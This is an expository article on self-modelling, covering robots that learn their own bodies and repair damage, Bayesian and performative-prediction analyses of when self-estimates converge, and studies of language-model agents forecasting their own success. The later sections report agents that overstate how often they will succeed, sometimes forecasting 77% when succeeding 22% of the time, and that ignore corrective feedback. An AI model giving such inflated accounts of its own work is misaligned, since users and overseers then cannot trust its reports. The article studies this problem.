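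Early in training, the network in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* tended to predict a completely black image. Most pixels in each training image were black background, so the network could get most of them right without modeling the robot's body. The researchers restarted training when this happened and had the network concentrate on the middle of the image for the first 200 steps.

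A robot can also succeed at a task despite errors in its self-model. Evarts reports that the 2019 arm completed every pick-and-place trial when it could recalibrate its position between steps, but 44% of trials without outside feedback. Recalibration had made up for errors in the self-model, so the perfect score reflects the performance of the whole control system more than the accuracy of the self-model.

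Even measurements from outside the robot can be wrong. Chen and colleagues tested their self-model on poses it had not encountered, but the scans they treated as the truth, which they describe as noisy, came from the same five cameras as the training data. If poor calibration shifted every scan by a centimetre in the same direction, the model could learn the shift and the test would not detect it. A physical test is more likely to reveal such an error. In simulation, the model predicted that 95 planned movements would avoid an obstacle, and 92 of them did.

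The 2026 arm gave different results in different physical tests. When Chen and Tan used markers to measure the hand's position in 15 poses, their self-model's median error was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the arm's standard model. But when the arm reached for targets without feedback, the standard model did better on the 12 targets that both models could handle, with a median miss of 4.8 mm against 6.0 mm. The two models used different programs to calculate the joint angles, which may account for some of the difference. Marker feedback then reduced the self-model's median miss from 6.2 to 4.3 mm across the 14 targets for which it had found a solution.

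### Finding and repairing damage

A self-model can help a robot detect and locate damage. Chen and colleagues disconnected a motor so that one joint stayed at 90 degrees. The robot compared a new scan of its body with the shape its model predicted, and the error was much larger than before the damage. It then searched for the joint angles that would make the model match the scan. The search put the disconnected joint at about 90 degrees whatever the command, which identified the fault.

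The researchers also attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The prediction error rose again, but this time the inferred joint angles matched the commands, so the motors were working and the shape of the body had changed. This diagnosis assumes that either a motor is faulty or the body has changed shape, but not both. Chen and colleagues left simultaneous and more complicated changes to future work.

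The robot needed one scan to make a diagnosis but 50 to relearn its shape. It didn't have to start again, because most of what it had learned about its body was still correct. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* likewise retrained an existing model after replacing a straight link with a bent one. The researchers tried this with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 new images, and the error fell as training continued.

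Sometimes a person already knows what has broken. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that predicts a robot's motion from its recent movements and a written description of the damage. With this description, the robot might not have to find the fault itself. But if the description names the wrong part, the robot could start from a false model of its body.

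A damaged robot can sometimes recover with a partly wrong self-model, if it finds enough behaviours for which the model works. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) gave a six-legged robot a self-model and had it learn to avoid behaviours that worked differently in the model and in reality. They tested the robot with missing legs, broken legs and failed motors.

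Other methods adjust the robot's movements without modelling its body. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), these methods can do very well on clearly defined tasks but often rely on the damaged robot still resembling a simulation of the intact one. Self-modelling needs many samples but can handle much larger changes. It also seems to help more with complicated bodies. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, the advantage of a self-model over direct learning rose with the robot's degrees of freedom, and a straight-line relationship accounted for 90% of the variation in that advantage (R² = 0.90).

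### Where correction breaks down

These methods work because the robot tests its predictions against sensor readings that its self-model cannot alter. A tilt sensor gives the same reading whichever candidate model the robot prefers. The body also keeps its shape while the robot studies it, so the sixteenth reading adds to the evidence from the first. Observations of an agent's refusals don't accumulate in the same way if the agent refuses more often when its prompt states how often it refuses.

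But the outside signal may be poor. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that blur and image noise impaired shape prediction, movement planning and recovery from damage. Cleaning the images and separating the robot from its background brought performance close to normal. However, cleaning can't restore information that the images never contained. One section of Chen and Tan's simulated arm was a nearly uniform cylinder, which looked almost the same however far it turned about its own axis. They had to mark that section in the images to determine which joint moved it.

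As a robot's body wears, its old data gradually stops describing its current body. If the robot trains equally on 10,000 images from before a joint loosened and 50 from afterwards, its self-model will mostly describe the old body. Slow wear is also easy to miss. A joint that loosens by a tenth of a millimetre each week may never cause a sudden jump in error, so a robot that compares each week only with the one before could overlook it. Comparing new errors with those of the original body would reveal the accumulated change.

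Contact with objects creates a different difficulty, because the body's shape may then depend on more than its joint angles. A heavy load can make an arm sag without changing its joint sensor readings. The self-model in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* had little chance to learn about contact, because the data-collection program treated a joint's failure to reach its position within a second as a collision and stopped moving in that direction. The paper suggests adding sensors for joint torque or motor current, which would help a self-model account for changing loads in flexible robots.

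More data cannot correct a self-model if none of its possible settings describes the true body. This can happen with continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like a tentacle. In a common design, motors pull on tendons to bend a flexible backbone, and there are no joint angles to measure. The robot's shape depends on friction, gravity and its previous shape. The same command might leave the tip at 40 mm when the robot arrives from the left and at 50 mm when it arrives from the right. A model that receives only the command must predict the same position in both cases. If it predicts 45 mm, it will be wrong by 5 mm every time, however many examples it gets.

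In *BendGS*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared earlier self-models with their own on a real robot of this kind. The self-model from Chen and colleagues had more than nine times the new model's error in tip position, and the single-camera self-model had more than 35 times. The new model estimates the robot's current shape from images and predicts how the next change in command will alter it, so it can predict different shapes for the same command.

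This comparison favours the new model, because the older ones did not receive the robot's current shape. On the real robot, assuming that nothing had moved gave a tip-position error only about 20% larger than the new model's, and smaller errors in the body's shape and the tip's direction. But in simulation, the same assumption gave about 15 times the new model's tip-position error. The new model also assumes that the backbone neither stretches nor twists, so it would make persistent errors on a robot whose backbone did either.

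## Under what conditions does correction by feedback converge?

Correction by feedback converges when repeated updates bring a self-model ever closer to one final version, which can still be wrong. Whether a self-model converges, and whether the result is accurate, depends on which feedback the agent gets, what the self-model can express, and whether adopting a new self-description changes the agent's behavior.

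### A fixed target and honest feedback

Correction is most reliable when the true value does not change and the feedback is accurate. Robots that measure their own rigid, undamaged bodies nearly meet both conditions.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of a certain kind of task, but its seed puts the rate at 80%. How far feedback should move the estimate depends on how much evidence the seed is treated as. A Beta distribution, which gives a density for every possible success rate p, is a convenient way to express this. Beta(8,2) has a density proportional to p⁷(1 − p) and an average of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. Using it as the seed treats the agent as having already seen eight successes and two failures.

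The agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at four. If its true success rate were p, the chance of this result would be proportional to p⁴(1 − p)⁶. By Bayes' rule, we multiply this by the prior, p⁷(1 − p), which gives p¹¹(1 − p)⁷, or Beta(12,8). The new estimate is the mean of this distribution, 12/20 = 0.60. In general, the estimate is (8 + successes)/(10 + attempts), so 36 successes in 90 attempts would give 44/100 = 0.44.

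After n attempts, the seed still adds an average error of 4/(10 + n), which is 0.2 after 10 attempts and 0.04 after 90. At 90 attempts, chance alone typically moves the estimate by 0.05, about as much as the seed does. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, cites the general result that updated beliefs concentrate on the true value if the model is correct.

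A more confident seed takes longer to correct. Beta(800,200) also averages 0.8, but after the same 36 successes in 90 attempts it gives 836/1,090, or about 0.77. If a seed gives zero probability to rates below 0.5, its estimate can never reach 0.4, because Bayes' rule multiplies the seed's probabilities by the likelihood of the data, and zero stays zero. The estimate would approach 0.5 instead.

Dishonest or careless grading also changes the value to which the agent's estimate of its success rate converges. If the agent's true success rate is 0.4 and the grader passes a quarter of its failures, its apparent success rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. The estimate converges to 0.55, and further attempts only make the agent more confident in it.

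### Feedback only on the tasks an agent attempts

Many agents choose which tasks to attempt, which determines what feedback they get. Suppose an agent attempts only the kinds of task at which it expects to succeed more than half the time. For one kind, its true success rate is 0.8 but its seed gives 0.3. The agent declines every such task, so it never gets the feedback that would correct its estimate.

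An agent does test an overoptimistic seed. If the seed is Beta(8,2) and the true rate is 0.3, the agent starts attempting tasks and mostly fails. After about 15 attempts, its estimate has fallen to (8 + 4.5)/(10 + 15) = 0.5, and it stops attempting them. It now correctly declines these tasks, but its estimate stays near 0.5, above the true rate of 0.3.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. People and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change. Denrell and March suggest that this is because anyone who repeats what has worked gets less information about everything else, whereas observers usually attribute it to character or culture.

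Even an accurate seed can turn into a lasting underestimate. Suppose the seed is Beta(6,4), whose mean of 0.6 equals the true rate. The estimate falls to 0.5, and the agent stops, as soon as its failures outnumber its successes by two. The chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or about 44%, by a standard result on random walks. The other 56% of agents keep going and converge on 0.6. The average final estimate across all agents is therefore about 0.56, a signed bias of about −0.04, even though every agent started with the right estimate and got accurate feedback.

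Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the negative bias remains even if a learner chooses a poorly rated option less often rather than avoiding it completely. For example, two agents with a true success rate of 0.6 might, by chance, succeed at 8 and 4 of their first 10 tasks. If the first agent then makes 100 more attempts and the second makes 5, and both succeed at 60% of these, their overall success rates become 68/110 = 0.62 and 7/15 = 0.47. Both estimates were off by 0.2 after the first 10 tasks, but now the first is only 0.02 too high while the second is still 0.13 too low.

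The obvious remedy is to have the agent attempt some tasks it would normally decline. With a seed of Beta(3,7) and a true rate of 0.8, the estimate passes 0.5 after about seven attempts. If the agent tries one in twenty of the tasks it would otherwise decline, it needs about 140 such tasks to make seven attempts. After that, it attempts every task and learns quickly. These trials do little harm when a failure wastes a few minutes of computing, but much more when a failure deletes a customer's files. A developer could run them in a test environment if success is about as likely there as in real use.

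Choosing one's own tests isn't harmful in itself. The four-legged robot of 2006 chose movements on which its candidate models disagreed, regardless of how well it expected them to go, so wrongly expecting a movement to go badly did not stop it from trying that movement.

### A self-model that cannot express the truth

Some self-models can't represent the truth, like the tendon-driven robots' self-models that received only the latest command. An agent has the same problem if it estimates a single success rate for all its tasks but succeeds at 90% of short ones and 30% of equally common long ones. Its estimate converges on 60%, which is wrong by 30 percentage points for every task.

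Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) show in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that in such cases, under certain conditions, beliefs concentrate on the available models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a model predicts the data than the true distribution would. Even the closest available models may still be poor.

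Berk shows that beliefs can fail to settle when more than one wrong model is left in contention. For example, suppose an agent considers only two success rates, 0.3 and 0.7, when the true rate is 0.5. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. After 55 successes and 45 failures, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 5,000 to 1, and the agent is almost certain that its rate is 0.7. Ten failures in a row would then bring the odds back to even, and ten more would make the agent almost certain of 0.3. Over a long enough life, it will swing between the two repeatedly.

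A false self-model can also make an agent learn false things about the world. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies a person who is certain that their ability a is ã, when its true value is a lower number, A. The person's output in each period depends on their action e, their ability a, an unknown outside fact φ and random noise. The person uses Bayes' rule to learn about φ and always takes the action that looks best.

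In one of the paper's examples, average output is a + φ − L(e − φ), where L is the loss when the action e doesn't match φ. The paper is about people, but its assumptions would also fit a software agent that shares jobs with a helper. In that case, a is the agent's skill, φ is the helper's skill, and e is the amount of work the agent hands over, which should match φ. Suppose both skills are actually 10, but the agent is certain that its own is 11. The paper assumes a smooth loss curve, but to keep the arithmetic simple, the loss here is half the difference between e and φ.

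1. The agent starts with the right view of the helper and hands over 10 units of work. It expects an output of 11 + 10 = 21 and gets 20 on average.
2. Since it won't lower its own figure, it attributes the shortfall to the helper. A skill of 9.33 would explain the result, because 11 + 9.33 − 0.5 × (10 − 9.33) = 20.
3. It now hands over only 9.33 units. That is too little for the real helper, so output falls to 19.67. The agent expected 20.33 and is disappointed again.
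4. It lowers its estimate of the helper to 8.89, hands over less still, and output falls to 19.44.
5. The process comes to rest at 8. The agent expects 11 + 8 = 19, and it gets 10 + 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 19.

These steps follow the paper's informal account, in which the agent changes its action so rarely that output averages out between changes. Heidhues and colleagues also prove that, under some regularity conditions, beliefs converge to the stable value when the agent adjusts its action every period. At that value, the agent's forecasts of output are correct on average, and its beliefs pass a statistical test that compares the noise it infers with the true noise. A developer who checked only whether the agent predicted its results correctly would find nothing wrong, even though the agent is wrong about both itself and the helper and produces less than it did at the start.

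The agent ended up worse off because it could act on what it learned. If it had been forced to keep handing over 10 units, its estimate of the helper would have stopped at 9.33 and output would have stayed at 20. When the loss is 0.8 of the mismatch instead of half, the estimate falls further, to 5, and output falls to 16, because the agent has to rate the helper lower to explain a larger loss that it caused itself.

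Underconfidence does much less damage. An agent that is certain its skill is 9 gets more output than it expects and so overestimates the helper. It then hands over too much work, and the resulting fall in output pulls its estimate back towards the truth. With the original loss, its estimate of the helper settles at 10.67 and output at 19.67. Heidhues and colleagues show that the loss from underconfidence cannot exceed the size of the error in ability, while the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of it.

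This seems to conflict with the hot stove effect, in which agents correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. The difference is whether the agent can lower its estimate of its own ability. If it can, it will do so after enough failures; otherwise it will attribute the failures to something else.

The mechanism works only if the best action depends on ability and on the outside fact in opposite ways, or depends very little on ability. If output depends only on the two skills combined, the errors cancel. An agent that rates its own skill at 11 and the helper's at 9 still has the right total of 20, so it will choose the right amount of effort for the pair. The agent doesn't have to start out certain of its ability. In another version of the model, a person who is unsure of their ability at first but overestimates their own contribution reaches the same outcome. An agent that grades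 its own share of the work too generously would be in a similar position.

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* tests the theory on people and supports it. Letting biased participants experiment and gather new information was ineffective and in some cases counterproductive. But convergence isn't guaranteed outside the conditions that Heidhues and colleagues set. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that the actions of a learner with a wrong model sometimes never converge.

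### A target that moves when the agent adopts the self-model

So far, the agent's estimate has had no effect on the truth, but adopting a self-description can change the disposition it describes. Statisticians have studied the same problem in other settings. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

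The usual response is to refit the model whenever new data come in. Someone puts a model with parameters θ into use, collects data from the world as it now is, fits a new model to those data and puts that one into use. Perdomo and colleagues write the step as

θ_next = the value of θ′ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ′) over data z drawn from D(θ),

where D(θ) is the distribution of data that the model in use gives rise to. They prove that repeated refitting converges on a single stable point if ε < γ/β.

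- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. When the parameters change by some distance, the distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
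- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The larger it is, the more steeply the loss rises on either side of the best fit.

To see why this condition works, suppose two starting models differ by a distance d. The data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, this change moves the best fit by at most βεd/γ. The two refitted models therefore differ by at most εβ/γ times the original distance, so every refit shrinks the gap if that factor is below 1. After t refits, the remaining error is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the initial error, a bound given in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026).

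Suppose a self-model consists of one number, θ, the rate at which an agent's prompt says it refuses medical questions. After reading the prompt, the agent actually refuses them at the rate a + εθ. Someone measures this rate and writes it into the prompt. With squared error as the loss, the best fit is the average, so the update is θ′ = a + εθ. Here β and γ both equal 2, so the condition is |ε| < 1. The description matches the behaviour at the fixed point a/(1 − ε), and each refit multiplies the difference between θ and this point by ε.

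| Refits | a = 0.3, ε = 0.5 | a = 1.32, ε = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed) | 0.900 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.638 | 0.514 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.609 | 0.476 |

Both agents have a fixed point at 0.6. The agent in the middle column moves halfway from 0.6 towards the rate its description states, so each correction halves the error. The agent in the right-hand column overcompensates, refusing less when the prompt states a high refusal rate and more when it states a low one. Its seed was off by only 0.05, but each correction makes the self-model less accurate, even though the corrections are honest and exact. The swings grow until they are limited by the fact that a rate can't go below 0 or above 1, and the description ends up alternating between 0.12 and 1.

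Smaller corrections can solve this problem. If the developer moves the stated rate only halfway towards the measured one, the right-hand agent goes from 0.65 to 0.595 and then to 0.6005. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse small steps, taking a single step of gradient descent after each round of data. Their guarantee doesn't cover this agent, because it has to hold whichever direction the data move in, and small steps work here because of that direction.

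If an agent conforms too strongly to its self-description, even small correction steps move the description away from the fixed point. Suppose the actual rate is −0.12 + 1.2θ, which again has a fixed point at 0.6. A seed of 0.65 leads to 0.66, then 0.672, and eventually to 1, while a seed of 0.55 leads down to 0. Both endpoints are accurate, because the agent does always refuse at 1 and never refuse at 0. But the people who wrote the seed determined which of these the agent reached, perhaps without meaning to.

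The limit on ε loosens if the model influences only part of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that when a share α of the data comes from a source the model doesn't influence, the effective sensitivity drops to (1 − α)ε. If 40% of the overcompensating agent's conversations took place without the prompt, the multiplier would shrink in magnitude from −1.2 to −0.72, and full refits would converge. The stable value would describe a mixture of conversations with and without the prompt. It would also move whenever the outside source changed, so the self-model would need refitting each time.

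Limited data can prevent exact convergence. If each refit of the agent in the middle column used only 100 new conversations, its stated rate would keep varying around 0.6, typically by about 0.06, however many refits took place. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, with enough data per refit and a stricter limit on ε, the model reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point and stays there.

Perdomo and colleagues also construct examples in which refitting fails to converge when any one of the assumptions about the loss is missing. In one, the loss is a straight line, so it has no curvature, and refitting jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. This makes the theorem hard to apply to a language model, since a neural network's loss does not in general have the required curvature as a function of the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore defines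 stability differently, with the data depending on the network's predictions instead of its weights. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour likewise changes the data it is fitted to, with the added difficulty that nobody knows ε in advance.

### Why a stable self-model need not be the best one

A stable self-model is accurate about the agent that has adopted it, but another self-model may still be preferable. Perdomo and colleagues give a biased-coin example that is easy to adapt to self-models. An agent gets two kinds of request equally often. Under its self-model, it accepts the first kind with probability 0.5 + θ and the second with probability 0.5 − θ. Its actual probabilities are 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.2θ) and 0.5 − (0.2 + 0.2θ), so it leans the same way as its description.

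If μ is the lean the agent would have without the description (0.2) and ε is the effect of the description (also 0.2), the stable value is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The agent then states 75% and 25%, and both figures are correct. But squared error on individual requests is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. With that self-model, the agent states 83% and 17% but acts at 77% and 23%. The description now exaggerates the lean, yet average squared error drops from 0.188 to 0.183 because the exaggeration makes the agent's behaviour more extreme and therefore easier to predict.

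A developer who scored self-models only by how well they predicted single acts would therefore prefer a slightly false one. The difference in this example is small, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it must be small when the description has a weak effect. If the loss changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, the stable and optimal parameters lie within 2Lε/γ of each other.

At a fixed point, a self-description can also be perfectly accurate about bad behaviour. Both agents in the earlier table are stable at a refusal rate of 0.6, so a developer who wants a rate of 0.2 will have to change the agent as well as the description.

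### When no accurate self-prediction exists

Some agents have no fixed point. For example, an agent might read a forecast of whether it will accept or refuse a request, and then do the opposite. Either forecast would be wrong once the agent read it.

A researcher who sees the forecast the agent reads, and doesn't show the agent their own prediction, can still predict its choice correctly every time. The agent could even have a true general description of itself: it does the opposite of any forecast it reads. But it can't read a correct forecast of its next choice before choosing.

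Economists raised the same question about public forecasts, which can change what people do. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a 1954 paper on election polls, argued that a correct public forecast can still exist. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their reasoning. Let P be the published forecast of a price and R(P) the price that results once people have reacted to it. If R is continuous and bounded, at least one forecast P* satisfies R(P*) = P*.

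For a single rate, the difference f(s) − s, where f(s) is again the agent's actual rate once it has adopted the stated rate s, can't be negative at s = 0, because no rate is below 0. It can't be positive at s = 1, because no rate is above 1. If f is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some s from 0 to 1, and stating that rate makes the description correct. For example, an agent whose refusal rate is always 1 minus the stated rate has a fixed point at 0.5. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many quantities at once, so an agent with twenty dispositions that all influence one another also has at least one accurate description, as long as its behaviour depends continuously on the description.

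The argument fails if behaviour changes abruptly at some stated value. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is always 0 when the stated value is 0.5 or more and always 1 when it is less. No stated value is stable, so repeated refitting alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

A little imprecision restores the fixed point but doesn't make it easy to find, and the proof that it exists doesn't show how to reach it. Suppose the agent misreads the stated rate by a random amount of up to 0.05 either way. Its actual rate then falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the stated rate rises from 0.45 to 0.55, with a fixed point at 0.5. But ε is −10 in that range, so if the stated rate starts at 0.51, successive refits give 0.4, 1 and 0. Correcting by a tenth of the measured gap each time would work, moving the stated rate from 0.51 to 0.499 and then to 0.5001.

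Palacio-Vera raises a similar objection to the economists' result. To calculate P*, the forecaster needs to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, but may never find this out. In his own model, people revise their expectations after each error. When enough of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers might when they avoid a road they expect to be busy, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how widely people believe it. When nearly all of them copy what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a forecast comes true if everybody believes it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

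### Limits on complete self-measurement

A different limit applies to agents that don't react to their own descriptions. Breuer's *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) proves that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they develop.

For classical systems, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives an intuitive reason, that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. If an agent's complete state takes 1,000 bits and its self-model occupies 100 of them, the agent has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states but only 2¹⁰⁰ possible self-models, so on average 2⁹⁰⁰ states share each self-model. Adding a second 100-bit self-model to monitor the first doesn't help, because the agent then has 2¹¹⁰⁰ states and 2²⁰⁰ combined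 descriptions, and an average of 2⁹⁰⁰ states still share each description. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves a general version of this point. It shows that extra capacity for observation at a higher level of a system can't produce a complete representation of the whole, and concludes that self-representation is at best heuristic.

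*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) reaches a related conclusion by a diagonal argument, which resembles the case of the contrary agent. An observer records the outcome of a test in its own state, for example by showing "yes" or "no". If the test is whether the observer is showing "no", neither answer can be right. A second observer could run this test on the first without this problem, because the second observer's answer isn't part of what it is measuring.

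These results concern only the complete state of an agent at one moment, and most useful self-knowledge is far less detailed. For example, a success rate accurate to the nearest percentage point is one of 101 numbers, so it fits into seven bits. The results also don't prevent an agent from knowing its own design, since a computer program can contain and print its entire source code.

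## Do language-model agents learn their own abilities from experience?

Language-model agents learn something about their abilities from experience, but not reliably. Most initially overestimate how often they will succeed. Some become more cautious after a few failures, and training that rewards accurate forecasts can remove much of the overestimate. When agents have to work out their strengths and weaknesses from a written record, they often do worse than they would without the record.

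### Forecasts before the first attempt

Barkan and colleagues showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. They asked each model to state the probability that it would get a task right in a single attempt, without solving it first. They warned in the prompt that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately. Some of the models can reason in hidden text before answering, and the researchers switched this off so that no model could solve a task before forecasting its result.

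Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still tended to give higher probabilities of success to the tasks they solved than to those they failed, so their AUROC was above 0.5, the score for random guessing. More capable models were not consistently better at predicting their own success. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and the ability to rank tasks by likelihood of success seemed to improve, but Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. Most Claude models also ranked tasks less accurately than several Llama and GPT models did.

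### Learning from costly failures

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned a dollar for correct code, lost a dollar for incorrect code and could decline any contract. Its earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in the prompt. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

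Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 improved the most. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model stayed somewhat overconfident, with average forecasts still above 50% on the ninth contract.

The models that earned more had become choosier, but they were only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Expected profit per contract is ½(h − f), where h is the share of solvable tasks the model accepts and f is the share of unsolvable ones. A model that accepts everything has h = f = 1 and earns nothing. If it instead accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per contract, even if it ranks the tasks as before. A model that ranked tasks at random would gain nothing by being choosier, because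 h and f would fall by the same amount.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions fitted their own forecasts, and they mostly did. For any given profit so far, each model had a threshold probability above which it nearly always accepted and below which it nearly always declined. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w),

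where w is the profit so far and u(w) is how much the model values it. Suppose a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 0.8. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar matters four times as much to it as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense.

Such decisions are rational given the forecasts, but they can still be poor. If a model predicts an 85% chance of success on tasks it solves only half the time, it will accept them all even with a cautious threshold of 80%, and earn nothing on average.

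This analysis assumes that the models act on the probabilities they state. A model that stated an 80% chance of success but acted as if the chance were 50% would also look risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from the confidence that guides a decision, although stated confidence predicted the models' decisions well.

It is also unclear how much the models learned about themselves in particular. The contracts came from 271 tasks that all the models originally tested had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could have ranked these perfectly using only general information about which tasks are hard for language models. The prompt also helped by including the information that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

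A model can learn from its results and still forecast above 50% on the ninth contract. For example, an agent that starts with the Beta(8,2) seed, accepts eight contracts and succeeds at four should estimate its success rate at (8 + 4)/(10 + 8) = 0.67. An agent that declines some contracts has fewer results to learn from. But GPT 4.1 accepted nearly every contract and hardly changed its forecasts, which would make sense only if it had started out much more confident in its initial estimate.

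### Why feedback may not be enough

Language models can also fail to use far more detailed feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how models correct their answers to problems, not their self-models. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the answer. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution. The tested model could make up to ten attempts.

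Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below that of an ideal model that used all the feedback. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15–25% below that level. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same wrong option. The researchers had another model classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 never fixed. On four tests, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human checkers agreed with 96% of the classifications in a sample.

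Overconfidence did not seem to be the cause, because the average probability a model gave to the words of its first answer did not predict whether it would later correct that answer. Jiang and colleagues also had models generate 25 answers and discard those they had already tried. This helped, but accuracy stayed below the target.

If agents treat feedback about themselves in the same way, accurate results will correct only part of a false self-model. But feedback about a self-model can be much simpler, because a developer can tell an agent that it solves 40% of its tasks, whereas GPT-4.1 mini had to withhold the answer.

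### Does working on a task improve the forecast?

An agent has more evidence about whether it will succeed at a task once it has started. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software repair tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventual success.

The researchers expected the forecasts to improve, but every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT 4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their ranking of the tasks. Then they slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail, and their ranking fell below its starting level. Most OpenAI models ranked tasks better as they worked. Across both families, only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better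 after submitting their work than after the first step. Allowing hidden reasoning made no clear difference.

Longer tasks can make early forecasts even less useful. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents halfway through such tasks were on average 77% confident of success, but succeeded 31% of the time. Their confidence predicted success only weakly until near the end. The researchers tried three ways of asking one model about its confidence, and all gave the same pattern.

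In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt 100 programming tasks and another, built on the same model, forecast the results. Before the work began, the forecasting agent could read the existing code but not run it. Afterwards, it could inspect the finished change. In a further version, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before giving a probability.

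| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

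After the work, Gemini had the largest gap between forecast and actual success, predicting 77% when it achieved 22%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher. Agents rarely underestimated themselves, with only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks below 30%. Before the work, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

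All three agents ranked tasks slightly worse after seeing the finished work, although with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the code would need the exact name of a browser setting, which the agent did not know. After seeing the finished code, the forecasting agent found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the code failed.

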